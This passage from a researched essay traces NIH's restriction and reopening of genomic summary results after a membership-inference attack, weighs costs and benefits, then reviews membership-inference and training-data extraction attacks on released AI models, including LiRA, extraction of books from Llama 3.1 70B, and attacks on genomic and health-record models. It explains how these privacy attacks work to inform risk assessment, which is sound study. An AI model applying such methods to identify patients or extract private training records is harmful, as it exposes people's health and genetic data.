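NIH gave institutions six months, until 1 May 2019, to designate studies already in its files as sensitive or ask for more time. COGR (2018), one of the associations that had supported the click-through, reported that the new rule took effect and the six months began on the day of the announcement. A request for more time kept a study's results closed until the institution decided. If NIH heard nothing, it opened the results, even if the institution had lost track of a ten-year-old study.

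The criteria mostly concern how much harm a disclosure would do, and only partly how easily an attacker could achieve one. They omit the number of participants, which largely determines whether the attack works. A study of 800 people with a common, unembarrassing condition would normally be open, although an attacker could detect nearly all of them. The attack would barely work on a study of 200,000 people, but that study could stay closed if it included a stigmatising trait. Harm and ease of attack often coincide, because studies of rare diseases and isolated populations tend to be small. But NIH could also have asked institutions for the sample size, and Visscher and Hill had shown how to use it.

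### What had changed by 2018

*Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, co-written by the genome institute's director, Eric Green, explains NIH's decision to restore open access. Its main grounds are that open summary results could greatly benefit research and patient care and that they pose a low risk to participants' privacy. It adds that researchers had kept publishing such results in journals throughout the restriction, and that others had built popular public collections of them. It also states that NIH knew of no reported case in which anyone had used them to match a person to a study, apart from research meant to show that it was possible.

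Some of the circumstances had changed since 2008, and not all in the direction of less risk:

| | August 2008 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack work? | Yes, in laboratory mixtures | Yes, and researchers had improved it |
| Known use outside research | None | None |
| People in a new study | Often several thousand | Often tens of thousands or more |
| Similar statistics open elsewhere | Major holders had just withdrawn theirs | Several widely used public collections |
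| Who has people's genotypes | Mostly researchers | Also testing companies, their customers and public genealogy sites |

NIH knew of no misuse when it restricted access to the statistics in 2008. It still knew of none in 2018, and this helped to end the restriction. Ten more years without a known case is some evidence that the risk was low, but NIH's files were closed for nearly all of that time, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. The public collections that others ran are better evidence, because they were open to attack throughout.

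Those collections also weakened the case for restriction, since closing NIH's files did less good when similar information was freely available. But a public table from one study doesn't expose the participants in a different study. Journal articles did describe the same studies as NIH's files, but NIH notes that publications contain only a small number of the results. An attacker needs thousands of SNPs, so a paper listing the 20 strongest associations isn't enough, and the restriction still withheld the full tables that made the attack possible.

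Larger studies are a sounder reason for confidence, but NIH didn't give that reason. In 2019 it still said that the summary results in its repositories typically covered hundreds or thousands of people, and the attack can work well on groups of that size. Larger new studies also couldn't protect people in the old ones, because the tables NIH closed in 2008 covered the same number of people when it reopened them.

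Meanwhile, NIH's reassurance that few people outside research could read a dense genetic profile no longer held. By 2018 companies were selling such profiles to the public, and many customers had put theirs online. In 2019 NIH still acknowledged that anyone who held a participant's genomic information could carry out the attack.

NIH reopened access without having adopted a defence that stopped the attack. It had decided that the small remaining risk was worth accepting for most studies, given what scientists and doctors could do with the data. NIH described the new arrangement as more proportional to the risk and credited public comments, which had increasingly favoured wider access. Much of that reasoning was available in 2009, but since then NIH had gained, mainly, a decade of experience and a much clearer view of the benefits.

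### The draft policy of December 2025

NIH has since moved towards tighter control of other genetic data. On 18 December 2025 it published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, prompted partly by national security rules meant to keep Americans' sensitive data from certain foreign governments. The draft policy (NIH, 2025) would require NIH-funded research to keep genomic data, protein data, personal health data, images of the head and several other types of data under controlled access. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed to it and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it.

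NIH treats summary results differently, naming them, together with summarised results from clinical trials, as an example of data that "typically should not be controlled". NIH could easily have closed the tables again in a revision focused on security, so its position is a notable endorsement of the 2018 decision.

However, the wording gives less protection than it might seem to. It appears in the notice's request for public comments, where NIH mentions guidance it "may provide" later. The proposed rules define genomic summary results but do not exempt them. Institutions would also have to assess any data type that isn't on the mandatory list, considering stigmatising traits and the possibility of re-identification. A cautious institution could use those criteria to restrict a summary table. Data shared before the policy took effect would not have to be withdrawn, so the tables reopened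 in 2019 could stay open in any case.

NIH received 142 comments on the draft policy by the 18 March deadline and published them in April, when the policy was still a proposal (NIH, 2026). Some researchers objected to the cost of the security standards for de-identified data such as brain scans, which they said smaller institutions could not meet. The 2018 rule on summary results was still in force that spring, and in guidance dated 25 March, NIH instructed its own scientists to follow it.

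## What did ten years of restriction cost, and what did it protect?

When NIH reopened most of its summary results in 2018, nobody had good measurements of the benefit of open access or the risk to participants. But researchers had counted how many studies shared their results and how long applicants waited for restricted data. In late 2017, more than a hundred scientists, companies and other organisations had also told NIH what they thought was at stake.

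### What changed after the attack

In *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2011), Johnson, Leslie and O'Donnell surveyed 643 studies published between November 2002 and July 2010, nearly all that existed. They estimated how many SNPs a reader could get results for from each study, either openly or by applying. Of the 643, 499 gave results for fewer than 500 SNPs, and only 95 offered, or potentially offered, the full table of results.

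They then compared studies published before and after 1 October 2008, about a month after Homer and colleagues' paper. A slightly smaller share of the later studies offered results for 500 or more SNPs (p below 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation), while the share offering results for at least 11 SNPs rose slightly. Some authors had apparently stopped offering their full tables at all, since the survey would still have counted tables available by application. The timing suggests that the attack contributed, though the field was changing in other ways too.

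Of the 144 studies that had originally offered results for 500 or more SNPs, 35 had changed their terms of access by July 2010, all to make access more restrictive. Eleven no longer supplied results by the route their authors had first given. However, results from 84 of the 144 were still open to anyone with an internet connection or a journal subscription. NIH had closed its own databases, but it didn't control websites run by journals or other people.

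Johnson and colleagues also found that several research groups had published large numbers of results obtained from other people's studies. Access agreements generally prohibited users from sharing the data but were vaguer about statistics derived from it, and Johnson and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone had broken an agreement. They concluded that nobody can consider results safe once they have been public, even after a withdrawal, because someone may have kept a copy. This also applies to the 35 studies that tightened access, at least where the results had been open, so those restrictions protect participants only from people who didn't download the files in time and can't get them from someone who did.

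Johnson and colleagues, two of whom worked at an NIH institute, still thought that controlled access had reduced the overall risk. That is plausible, since a casual snooper is much more likely to use an open file than to hunt for an old copy. But they also found seven studies that had at some point exposed people far more than a table of averages could, by making individual participants' genotypes freely available. Four of these studies didn't require any application.

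### Most researchers didn't share anyway

Thelwall, Munafò and colleagues (2020), in *Is useful research data usually shared?*, looked for complete summary results in 314 papers from 2010 and 2017 that reported new genome-wide association studies:

| How the paper offered full results | 2010 (152 papers) | 2017 (162 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Free online | 0 | 12 |
| On request to the authors | 0 | 15 |
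| By application to an archive | 4 | 10 |
| Broken link or not findable | 3 | 3 |
| Not offered in the paper | 145 | 122 |

The share of papers offering full results rose from 3% in 2010 to 23% while NIH's restriction was in force, though most of this sharing still required someone's permission. The 2010 figure is lower than Johnson and colleagues' survey would suggest, partly because Thelwall and colleagues counted only what the paper itself offered.

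Sharing also remained uncommon after NIH lifted the restriction. In *Sharing GWAS summary statistics results in more citations*, Reales and Wallace (2023) checked 5,756 studies against the GWAS Catalog, a public collection co-run by NIH's genome institute. Only 10.5% had full summary results there. Among studies published in 2021, more than two years after NIH reopened its tables, 21% did.

The restriction therefore can't explain most of the missing data. Thelwall and colleagues list other reasons for not sharing data, including the work of preparing files and the fear that a rival will publish first. *Workshop proceedings*, from a meeting organised by the GWAS Catalog, also cites a lack of common standards. But the restriction may have had an indirect effect. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the controversy over the attack made researchers wary of any kind of sharing, and a scientist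 who already disliked preparing files could now give privacy as a reason not to share.

### Months of waiting

*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) reports a survey that included 80 researchers who had obtained data from dbGaP, NIH's main archive. For their first request, 30 waited less than three months and another 30 waited three to four months. Those who had applied more than once waited about as long the second time. Just over half needed some form of ethics review, and only about a third agreed the process was easy.

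A straightforward application for cancer genome data took two to three months at the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019). Each yearly renewal required a progress report. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry.

These delays mostly concern individual-level data, and they probably overstate how much restricting summary results slowed scientists in later years. From 2014, NIH allowed a combined request, so a scientist might wait three months once and then have access to hundreds of tables.

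The delays understate the cost in one respect, because a survey of applicants leaves out everyone who never applied. Researchers interviewed for *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* (2014) could get data quickly only from open databases and from their own or their collaborators' files. When those failed, they tried restricted archives and found the process slow and frustrating. Some projects probably ended at that point, but nobody counted them.

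Controlled access also puts small laboratories at a disadvantage. *Genomics and Privacy* (2011) points out that open data takes almost no effort to access, for small laboratories and large research centres alike. Applying for controlled data takes roughly the same paperwork for everyone, so it is a greater burden for a team of three than for an institute with its own lawyers.

Restricting access also takes up data holders' time. *Data sharing policy design for consortia* (2014) describes project managers for whom handling data access had become a full-time job that grants rarely paid for. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2024) reports a worldwide survey of access committee members, in which 17% of the committees received more than 100 requests a month and 71% of members had job descriptions that didn't mention the work.

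### Did open results get more use?

Reales and Wallace estimate that studies that openly shared their summary results received about 82% more citations than studies that didn't, after adjusting for the year, the journal's prestige and how much of the paper dealt with molecular or cellular biology. The advantage took two or more years to build up, which would fit with other scientists using the data in new papers.

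The true effect of sharing on citations is probably smaller than 82%. Reales and Wallace didn't adjust for the number of participants, and a study of 500,000 people is likely to attract more citations than a study of 2,000 whether or not the researchers share the results. If researchers also share results from larger studies more often, some of the 82% is due to study size. Earlier research on other kinds of biological data found citation advantages of 68% and 25%.

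The estimate also can't isolate the effect of controlled access, because the comparison group included both studies that shared no data and studies that shared data by application. NIH needed to know how much less people use a table when they must apply for it. Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire (2014), in *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*, report that researchers use restricted databases less than open ones, but add that the benefit of open access still needed to be quantified. In 2017 the GWAS Catalog told NIH that controlled access meant "very low usage", without giving a figure.

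### What geneticists told NIH

The GWAS Catalog was responding to NIH's proposal for a click-through agreement. Tiffin (2019) notes in *Potential risks and solutions for sharing genome summary data from African populations* that 79% of the 109 respondents were scientific researchers and that 37 appeared to have used a template written for users of the ExAC and gnomAD databases. Two of the 37 had left in the template's instruction to describe their own research. The number of letters is therefore a poor guide to opinion, but some respondents gave evidence of their own.

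ExAC and gnomAD are public databases of how often genetic variants occur. Their leaders, Daniel MacArthur and Jessica Alfoldi of the Broad Institute, reported that more than 200,000 users had viewed their pages over 10 million times in three years. Diagnostic laboratories had used the databases to analyse over 50,000 families with rare diseases. Genomics England used gnomAD on every genome in a national project. Some patients in the project had waited up to 28 years for a diagnosis. Clare Turnbull, a British cancer geneticist, warned that if the databases became harder to access, doctors could misclassify variants and harm patients.

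This is strong evidence that open frequency tables are valuable, but we can learn little from it about the harm NIH's restriction did, because both databases were already open and the respondents were describing what a new barrier would destroy. The existing restriction did less harm because gnomAD was available, so a doctor who wanted to know how common a variant was didn't need NIH's files.

The gnomAD database couldn't replace each study's table of links between variants and a disease. Erin Ware and ten colleagues pointed out that newer methods, including those that add up thousands of tiny genetic effects, need the full table. Lea Davis of Vanderbilt University said summary results had led to insights in at least five recent papers. Janna Hutz, who worked at the drug company Eisai, had several times failed to get summary results that academics could obtain, because some participants hadn't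 agreed to commercial use. Hutz cited research showing that drugs aimed at genetically supported targets are about twice as likely to win approval. Delays to such work could have harmed patients far more than scientists, though none of the respondents tried to estimate how much more.

Jeffrey Barrett put the risk of open access at "very close to zero", and MacArthur and Alfoldi knew of no incident in which their databases had put a participant at risk. But gnomAD's safety record is weak evidence about the risk in disease studies. An attacker has little reason to look for someone in a frequency table that isn't tied to a disease, because finding them wouldn't reveal a diagnosis.

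Ben Neale, also of the Broad Institute, had a better example from psychiatric genetics, where full results for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism were already free online. He knew of no participant in any study whom open summary results had harmed. He therefore opposed having any "sensitive" category, arguing that it would reinforce the stigma of mental illness and slow research into it. This is a good argument for opening the results of large psychiatric collaborations, whose size makes membership hard to detect, but it doesn't extend to a single clinic's study of 800 patients, where membership is easier to detect. Michael Boehnke, a biostatistician at the University of Michigan, accepted an exception for rare diseases, stigmatising conditions and special populations, but wanted NIH to check that institutions didn't overuse it.

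### The case for keeping protection

Tribal organisations asked for a way to change their minds, which open access can't provide. The Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians wanted any member to be able to withdraw their information if it was causing harm, even if that invalidated the study. The tribe also wanted a tribal review board to approve data before it reached NIH, and warned that unlimited and indefinite use of summary results would endanger trust. The Southcentral Foundation, a tribal health organisation, asked for tribal approval in addition to individual consent. It complained that NIH staff kept pressing for data sharing that contradicted what most tribes require as sovereign nations.

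NIH's final policy met these requests only in part, because it let the submitting institution, not the tribe, decide whether a study was sensitive.

The National Society of Genetic Counselors objected to opening old results unless participants had explicitly agreed to public sharing or an ethics board had approved it. It also noted that researchers have an incentive to classify their data as non-sensitive, and that a trait can become sensitive as science or social attitudes change. The last point is serious because reclassifying a trait later would do little to protect participants whose results were already public.

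The genetic testing company 23andMe questioned how much the lack of known attacks proved, since the supply of genotypes was growing and it alone had tested more than two million customers. It thought results on stigmatising traits should stay restricted by default. It also had a commercial reason for caution, because it feared that even a harmless demonstration using its data could threaten the business.

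Participants disagreed about public release. Pereira and colleagues describe a trial in which 84% of 323 participants in genomic research initially agreed to the public release of their own genetic data. After researchers explained all the options, including controlled access, 53% still chose public release. At a Texas cancer biobank, 14 of 37 people who had agreed to public release changed their minds after a teaching session. Most of these volunteers were quite ill and trusted their doctors, so other groups might be more reluctant. But they were deciding about individual genomes, which reveal much more than averages do. The results suggest that most participants would accept open summary tables, and that many people who agree to public release haven't understood it.

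### African populations

Tiffin, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, argues that both the benefits and the risks of open results are unusually large for African populations. African genomes are more varied than those of the rest of the world, so frequencies from African groups are especially useful for finding which variants cause disease, in Africans and everyone else. But the same variety also makes it possible to identify a particular community from a table of averages.

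Tiffin describes how someone could take the published frequencies for an ethnic group, look up variants that other studies have linked to some trait, and announce that the group is prone to it. They wouldn't need to identify anyone or have anyone's genome, and a larger study would offer no protection, since it only makes the group's frequencies more accurate. The prediction could easily be wrong, because most research linking variants to traits has used people of European descent, but it could still be used against a minority in a country with ethnic tensions.

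Tiffin proposes treating all African populations as sensitive under NIH's policy, which also covers the projects NIH funds in Africa. Researchers could send a limited number of simple queries to a beacon. Registered users could see averages for large regions such as West Africa, and a committee would review requests for more detail. Averaging over a region would make it much harder to single out a community, but it would also hide some of the local differences that make the data useful. The attacks on beacons also show that beacons protect individuals less well than Tiffin assumes.

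Alicia Martin, a geneticist at the Broad Institute who works with indigenous and underprivileged populations, told NIH that tighter control over these groups' summary results would probably worsen existing gaps in health. If European results are freely available and African results require an application, researchers in a hurry will use the European ones, and the resulting tests and drugs may work less well for Africans.

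A rule for a whole continent seems too broad, since some communities may want their results open. MacArthur and Alfoldi thought restrictions should follow the wishes of the population concerned. That is a better principle, but NIH would have had to ask those populations what they wanted, and it had heard mainly from people who use the data. Tiffin found no African respondents among the 109 and no registered African representatives at NIH's 2016 workshop.

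### What the restriction may have protected

Participants in small studies of stigmatising conditions, where the attack works best and a correct result reveals the most, were the most likely to have benefited from the restriction. Johnson and colleagues judged that between 44 and 79 of their 643 studies still put participants at some risk in 2010, using a guideline that treats 500 or more SNP results as potentially unsafe. They thought this range might be too high, because some of the studies were very large or didn't publish allele frequencies. The restriction probably did little for most participants and more for a minority, though nobody knows whether it stopped any attacks.

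Restriction may also have protected trust. Tiffin points to the Havasupai, a Native American people whose legal dispute over genetic research left other Native Americans wary of taking part. That dispute wasn't about summary results, but it shows how much research can lose when a community feels scientists have misused its DNA. If restricting a few hundred tables prevented a similar loss, it may have been worth the delays. But no one compared recruitment before and after 2008, or between studies that did and didn't promise controlled access.

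NIH restricted all its studies' tables at once, so it had no open tables of its own for comparison and the effect of the restriction was hard to measure. In 2010, once Visscher and Hill had shown how to identify large, low-risk studies, NIH could have reopened a random half of them and counted the papers that used each half over the next few years. Even without an experiment, researchers could have compared the 35 studies that tightened access with similar studies among the 84 that stayed open.

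The protection was harder to measure, but NIH could have used Visscher and Hill's formula to calculate how exposed each table was. Researchers who stay in touch with their volunteers could have asked them whether anyone had learned of their participation without being told, and whether open results would make them less willing to join another study.

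## How well do these attacks work on released weights?

Developers have no equivalent of Visscher and Hill's formula for AI models, so they usually have to attack a model to find out how exposed its training records are. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. On ordinary language models, one of the strongest membership attacks does only somewhat better than guessing. One released model can reproduce a novel almost word for word, and attacks on medical models detect some patients almost without error.

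### Testing a model for one record

The simplest attack relies on models' tendency to predict their training records better than other records. It flags a record as training data if the model's loss on it, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, is below a cut-off. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) traces this attack to 2018. The attack makes many mistakes because some records are harder to predict than others. A model can easily predict a normal blood test it has never seen, and its loss on a strange record can stay high even after training on it.

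The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from 2022, allows for this difficulty. As Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) describe it in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the attacker trains many reference models of the same kind on similar data, some with the record and some without it. The attacker converts each model's confidence *p* in the correct answer to a score, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then fits one curve to the scores of models trained on the record and another to the scores of the rest, and works out which curve better explains the target model's score.

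Suppose models that never trained on a patient's scan typically give the right diagnosis 80% confidence, and models that trained on it give 95%. Converted to log-odds, these are scores of 1.39 and 2.94. If the target model gives 94%, its score is 2.75. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, that score is about 39 times as likely for a model that trained on the scan as for one that didn't.

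Visscher and Hill applied the same kind of ratio to allele frequencies, using a reference group where LiRA uses reference models. LiRA takes far more computation. An attacker can test a table of allele frequencies on a laptop, whereas Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 reference models for each set-up they tested.

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC can hide serious leaks, because an attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else scores only 0.505. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) therefore measures risk by the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attacker can identify with confidence.

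### Better training, weaker attacks

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier experiments exaggerated LiRA's power by attacking overfitted models, which predict their training records much better than new ones. They tested this on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Each model trained on about half of the photographs:

| How they trained the model | Accuracy on new photographs | Members identified at 0.1% false positives |
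|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| With those measures, starting from a network pretrained on other images | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The most accurate model leaked about a twentieth as much as the original, so developers didn't need to trade accuracy for privacy here.

Even these figures favour the attacker, because they rely on a threshold set using the target model's outputs on its own training data. A real attacker has to set the threshold using reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the middle model in the table, aiming for one false positive in 100,000. Assuming that 1% of candidates were members, only about 67% of flags were correct on average, and the figure varied widely between target models. When they retrained everything with different random choices, the attack flagged a substantially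 different set of photographs.

### Language models

In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that common membership attacks barely beat guessing on language models of up to 12 billion parameters. Some earlier attacks had seemed to succeed because the tests compared text from before a model's cut-off date with text from after it, so an attack could score well by recognising newer writing. But the attacks Duan's team tested were weak, because they avoided the computation that reference models require. It was therefore unclear whether they failed because the models were hard to attack or because the attacks were too weak.

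Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA by training more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from the web. When each model was trained on its text once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, with no steady trend by model size. Repeating the text made the attack stronger. The AUC was 0.62 for a model trained once on the full text and 0.74 for one trained twice on half as much text. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten, though at the very lowest false-positive rates the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later passes.

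Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members of one model's training data, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so choosing 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, equally strong evidence would have identified a text correctly about 2% of the time. An attacker could hardly use this to prove that a particular document was in the training data.

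These models were small by current standards because LiRA requires training more than a hundred copies of the model it attacks. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reason about larger models. The researchers trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they were trained on.

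That is very little space compared with the amount of text that a modern model reads. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a 1,000-token document. They also trained models on real text, using passages of 64 tokens, and measured how well the simple loss attack worked. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

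| Training passages | Storage available per passage | Attack's F1 score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 300 bits | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 73 bits | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 33 bits | 0.55 |

Current language models typically train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which leaves about 2 bits of memorization capacity per passage. At that ratio, the formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to their experiments predicts that the loss attack will do no better than guessing on an average passage.

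This is good evidence that most documents in a large web corpus are hard to detect, but weaker evidence about any particular document. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data and used a weaker attack than LiRA, and a model need not store every document equally well. A model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes, enough to hold thousands of novels in full.

### Measuring extraction from open weights

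To test for extraction, researchers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the exact words that follow. Anyone who has the weights can do this without generating text, by calculating the probability of each correct token given the ones before it and multiplying these together. Even if each token had a 90% chance, the probability of getting 50 in a row would be only about 0.5%, so a high probability for a long passage is strong evidence of memorisation.

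*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* counts a passage as extractable if a model prompted with its first 50 tokens has at least a 0.1% chance of generating the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors tested passages starting every ten characters through each book. They also checked for false alarms using books published after the models had finished training. In those books, no passage came near the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

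A developer who reports only an average extraction rate can miss books that the model has memorised almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel was extractable, and researchers regenerated nearly the whole book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, the extractable share was below 1%.

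The amount of text an attacker can extract also depends on the model and on how much of the text they already have. Pythia 12B, a smaller model trained on the same collection, had memorised almost none of Harry Potter. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

An attacker can sometimes tell that a text was in a model's training data without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data, and found that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. For some models, Morris and colleagues could detect training passages with an F1 score of 0.97 but could not extract any of them. A developer therefore can't substitute one test for the other.

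### Models of DNA

The closest parallel to the 2008 case is a model trained on the genomes of identifiable people. Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin (2025), in *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models*, built such models to produce synthetic genomes, which scientists might share more freely than real ones. They used data from 2,504 people in a public collection and wrote each person's variants on chromosome 22 as a line of text.

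The attack records how well the model predicts a person's real variants, then prompts the model with one of those variants and measures the genetic make-up of the profile it generates. A classifier trained on both measurements separates members from non-members. On average, this worked better than using the model's predictions alone, but the results varied considerably between groups of people. A model with 12 million parameters leaked less than one with 124 million, which had overfitted.

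Belfiore and colleagues also trained the classifier on people whose membership they already knew. A real attacker would need to find such people or train reference models to imitate them. The experiment shows that synthetic genomes aren't automatically anonymous, but it gives little basis for estimating how many participants an attacker would find in a real study.

*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* measures how often sequences planted in training data can be extracted from a model. The researchers fine-tuned four models on sets of 1,000 short DNA sequences, mostly from bacteria, yeast and other species, after adding random 64-letter sequences that appeared 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. They then tried to recover each planted sequence from its opening letters. A small model recovered about 10% of the sequences that appeared once and 88% to 100% of those that appeared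 20 times. Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters, recovered every planted sequence in the real DNA datasets, including those that appeared only once.

The Evo result is alarming for anyone who wants to fine-tune a large model on a small group of patients. But a random sequence stands out among real DNA, which may have made it easier to memorise. When the rest of the training data was also random, Evo recovered only about 63% of the sequences that appeared once. Human genomes are much more alike than random strings are, so most stretches of a patient's DNA would probably be harder to attribute to that patient. The membership attack in the same experiments was weaker, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79 across all four models.

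In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked Evo 2, the successor to Evo, as its developers had released it. They prompted it with 300 or 500 letters of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA found mainly in bacteria. For each prompt, they generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters and looked for groups of at least eight nearly identical ones, since a model that repeatedly produces the same long output may be reproducing its training data.

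In a search involving about 2.7 million continuations, Mao and colleagues found 888 such groups, of which 85 matched at least 500 letters of training data. Many of the matches can be explained by repetitive sequences or by the long stretches of DNA that related organisms share. After the researchers filtered out repetitive sequences and those that matched several records, 22 remained. Removing sequences with a near-identical relative in the collection that supplied the prompts left 11, and a stricter check left four, which came from two places in the training data.

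The attack recovered very little for a great deal of computing, and all the DNA was already public. But it used only the model's output, so it would also work on a hosted model that returned DNA sequences. None of these experiments similarly recovered a person's genome from a released model, and distinguishing a memorised genome from a relative's would be even harder with human DNA.

### Models of health records

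Some medical models learn from patients' histories written as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and predict which code comes next. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested whether one could reveal a sensitive diagnosis. They prompted it with part of a patient's record, having removed any codes directly related to the condition, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the generated histories included the diagnosis. For mental health conditions, which about 6% of the patients had, the results were:

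| What the attacker supplies | Flags that were correct | Affected patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and other demographics | No flags | 0% |
| First 10 codes | 89% | 0.4% |
| First 20 codes | 73% | 0.7% |
| First 50 codes | 72% | 11.4% |

An attacker who already has a long extract from a patient's record can sometimes fill in what is missing, but knowing only the patient's age and sex reveals almost nothing. Someone with such an extract might be an insurer with partial records or a former employee of the clinic, but is unlikely to be a stranger.

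These figures probably overstate memorisation, because a good medical model should be able to infer diagnoses. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which Tonekaboni and colleagues regarded as reasonable inference. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its histories. This could also be inference, since drinking can cause falls. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tries to separate memorisation from inference by adding controls that are clinically independent of the patient's condition.

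### Which records leak most

Repeated text is the easiest to extract. In the tests on books, even Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce passages from the King James Bible and a famous speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear all over the internet. Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts and texts used late in training tend to be easier to detect.

Models tend to memorise outliers as well as popular quotations. Popular quotations are rarely private, but an outlier in a medical dataset may be someone with a rare disease. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) audited models using seven large clinical datasets and measured the risk to each patient separately. Nature Asia describes the datasets as including medical images, heart recordings and health records. The attack succeeded almost every time for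 the most exposed patients.

Earlier studies reported results no better than chance, but Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* explains that they averaged the risk over all patients. Knolle and colleagues found that substantially more patients were highly exposed in larger models. Attacks also succeeded disproportionately often against underrepresented groups, which they defined by disease, race, insurance, sex or type of scan. These findings are the strongest evidence against releasing a medical model because its average risk is reassuring. A hospital could truthfully report that an attack fails on 99% of its patients even if the other 1% includes most of those with the rarest diagnoses.

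An attacker may not need the exact record that the model was trained on. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's future records, including some from after their health had changed. The paper mainly discusses the risk that the model might misdiagnose people who contributed data, which could happen without any attacker. But if the shift is large enough, someone with a patient's latest scan could perhaps use it to tell whether the model was trained on an older one.

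### A model and a table as targets

Both kinds of publication allow membership inference, but they expose people in different ways:

| | Table of allele frequencies | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What a strong membership attack needs | The person's genotype and a well-matched reference group | The person's record, similar data and the computing power to train reference models |
| What an attacker can recover without the full record | Some rare haplotypes | Sometimes long passages, given their opening |
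| What makes detection easier | More independent SNPs and fewer people | More storage per record, repeated training and unusual records |
| Who is exposed | Participants in small studies, fairly evenly | Often a minority, sometimes severely |
| How the publisher can estimate the risk | From a formula | By attacking the model |

Adding people to a genetic study reliably protects those already in it. More data also protects the average record in a model, but only if the model doesn't grow along with the data. When Hayes and colleagues kept the training data fixed at about 8 million texts, larger models leaked more. The fact that a model was trained on a million patients is therefore weaker evidence that their privacy is protected than the fact that a genetic table covers a million people.

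The publisher of a table also knows more about future attacks than the publisher of a model does. The likelihood-ratio test is the best possible attack on independent SNPs, so a table that withstands it today should still withstand attacks in ten years, unless attackers find a way to use information that the calculation left out. LiRA's results show only that an attack can do at least this well on a given model, and a better one may appear after the weights are public.

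Attacking a model is usually harder in practice than carrying out the genomic attack. An attacker who wants to run LiRA against a hospital's model needs a large set of similar patient records, and someone with access to those may have easier ways to learn about a patient. The genomic attack needs a reference group, which is much easier to get because public collections contain thousands of genomes.

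Jebreel and Sánchez report that membership attacks using a model's internal workings do only marginally better than those using its outputs. Releasing the weights adds more risk when the alternative is a service that returns only finished text, because the weights give attackers the exact probabilities that LiRA and the extraction measurements need. It adds much less for a medical model that already gives users its confidence in each diagnosis.

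### When membership reveals something

As with the 2008 tables, membership matters most when everyone in the data shares a condition. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients.

Learning that a page from the public web was in a training set usually reveals little about the person it describes. Anyone can already read the page, and if developers collect most of the web, an attacker would guess that it was included without running a test. A publisher who suspects copyright infringement may still care whether it was included. Membership can reveal more about a person if somebody posted the page without permission or has since deleted it, but extraction is then the greater danger because it can recover the text itself.

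Many specialised models are trained on both kinds of data. A developer might take a language model trained on trillions of words from the web and fine-tune it on several thousand notes from one cancer clinic. The web data would do little to hide the clinic's patients, because their notes would be a small set, used last and repeatedly in training.

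## Has anyone exploited such an attack, and would we know?

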